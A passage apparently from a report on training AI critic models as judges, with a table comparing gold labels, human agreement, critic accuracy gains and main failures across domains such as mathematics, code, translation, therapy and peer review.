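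These losses matter for critics that train policies, because during a long training run the policy's answers may start to resemble those of a stronger model than the one whose answers the critic was trained on. To address this, a developer could regularly add the policy's recent answers to the critic's training data. In mathematics the developer can label them quickly with an answer key, but in translation or therapy each update would need more expert time.

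### The domains compared

The table leaves out essay scoring, where critics differed widely in severity; summarization, where two panels' ratings were almost unrelated; and long rule sets, where there were no gold labels. Gains are relative to the same model without the training or to a comparable untrained model.

| Domain | Source of gold labels | Human agreement | Critic's result | Main failure |
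|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answer keys | Not needed | J1-70B: 73.1% to 86.0% | Loses accuracy on unseen questions and newer models' answers |
| Code | Tests | Not needed | J1-70B: 59.6% to 66.0% | Small critic near chance; older reward models did better |
| General chat | Website visitors' votes | Unknown | J1-70B: 65.9% to 66.3% | Almost no gain for the large critic |
| Translation | Professional translators | Professionals and crowd rank systems very differently | *Remedy-R*: competitive with leading metrics | Comments can miss errors that reverse the meaning |
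| Creative writing | Reddit upvotes | Not measured | *LitBench*, supervised: 58.1% to 78% | Near chance on most other writing tests |
| Therapy | Two CBT practitioners | Alpha of 0.23 to 0.72, depending on the skill | Untrained critic: correlation of 0.56 with practitioners | Agreement cut-off removed two central skills |
| Peer review | Human reviews | Kappa of about 0.35 between committees | Preferred to human reviews 85% of the time; base model 80% | Learned citation rules far more than better criticism |
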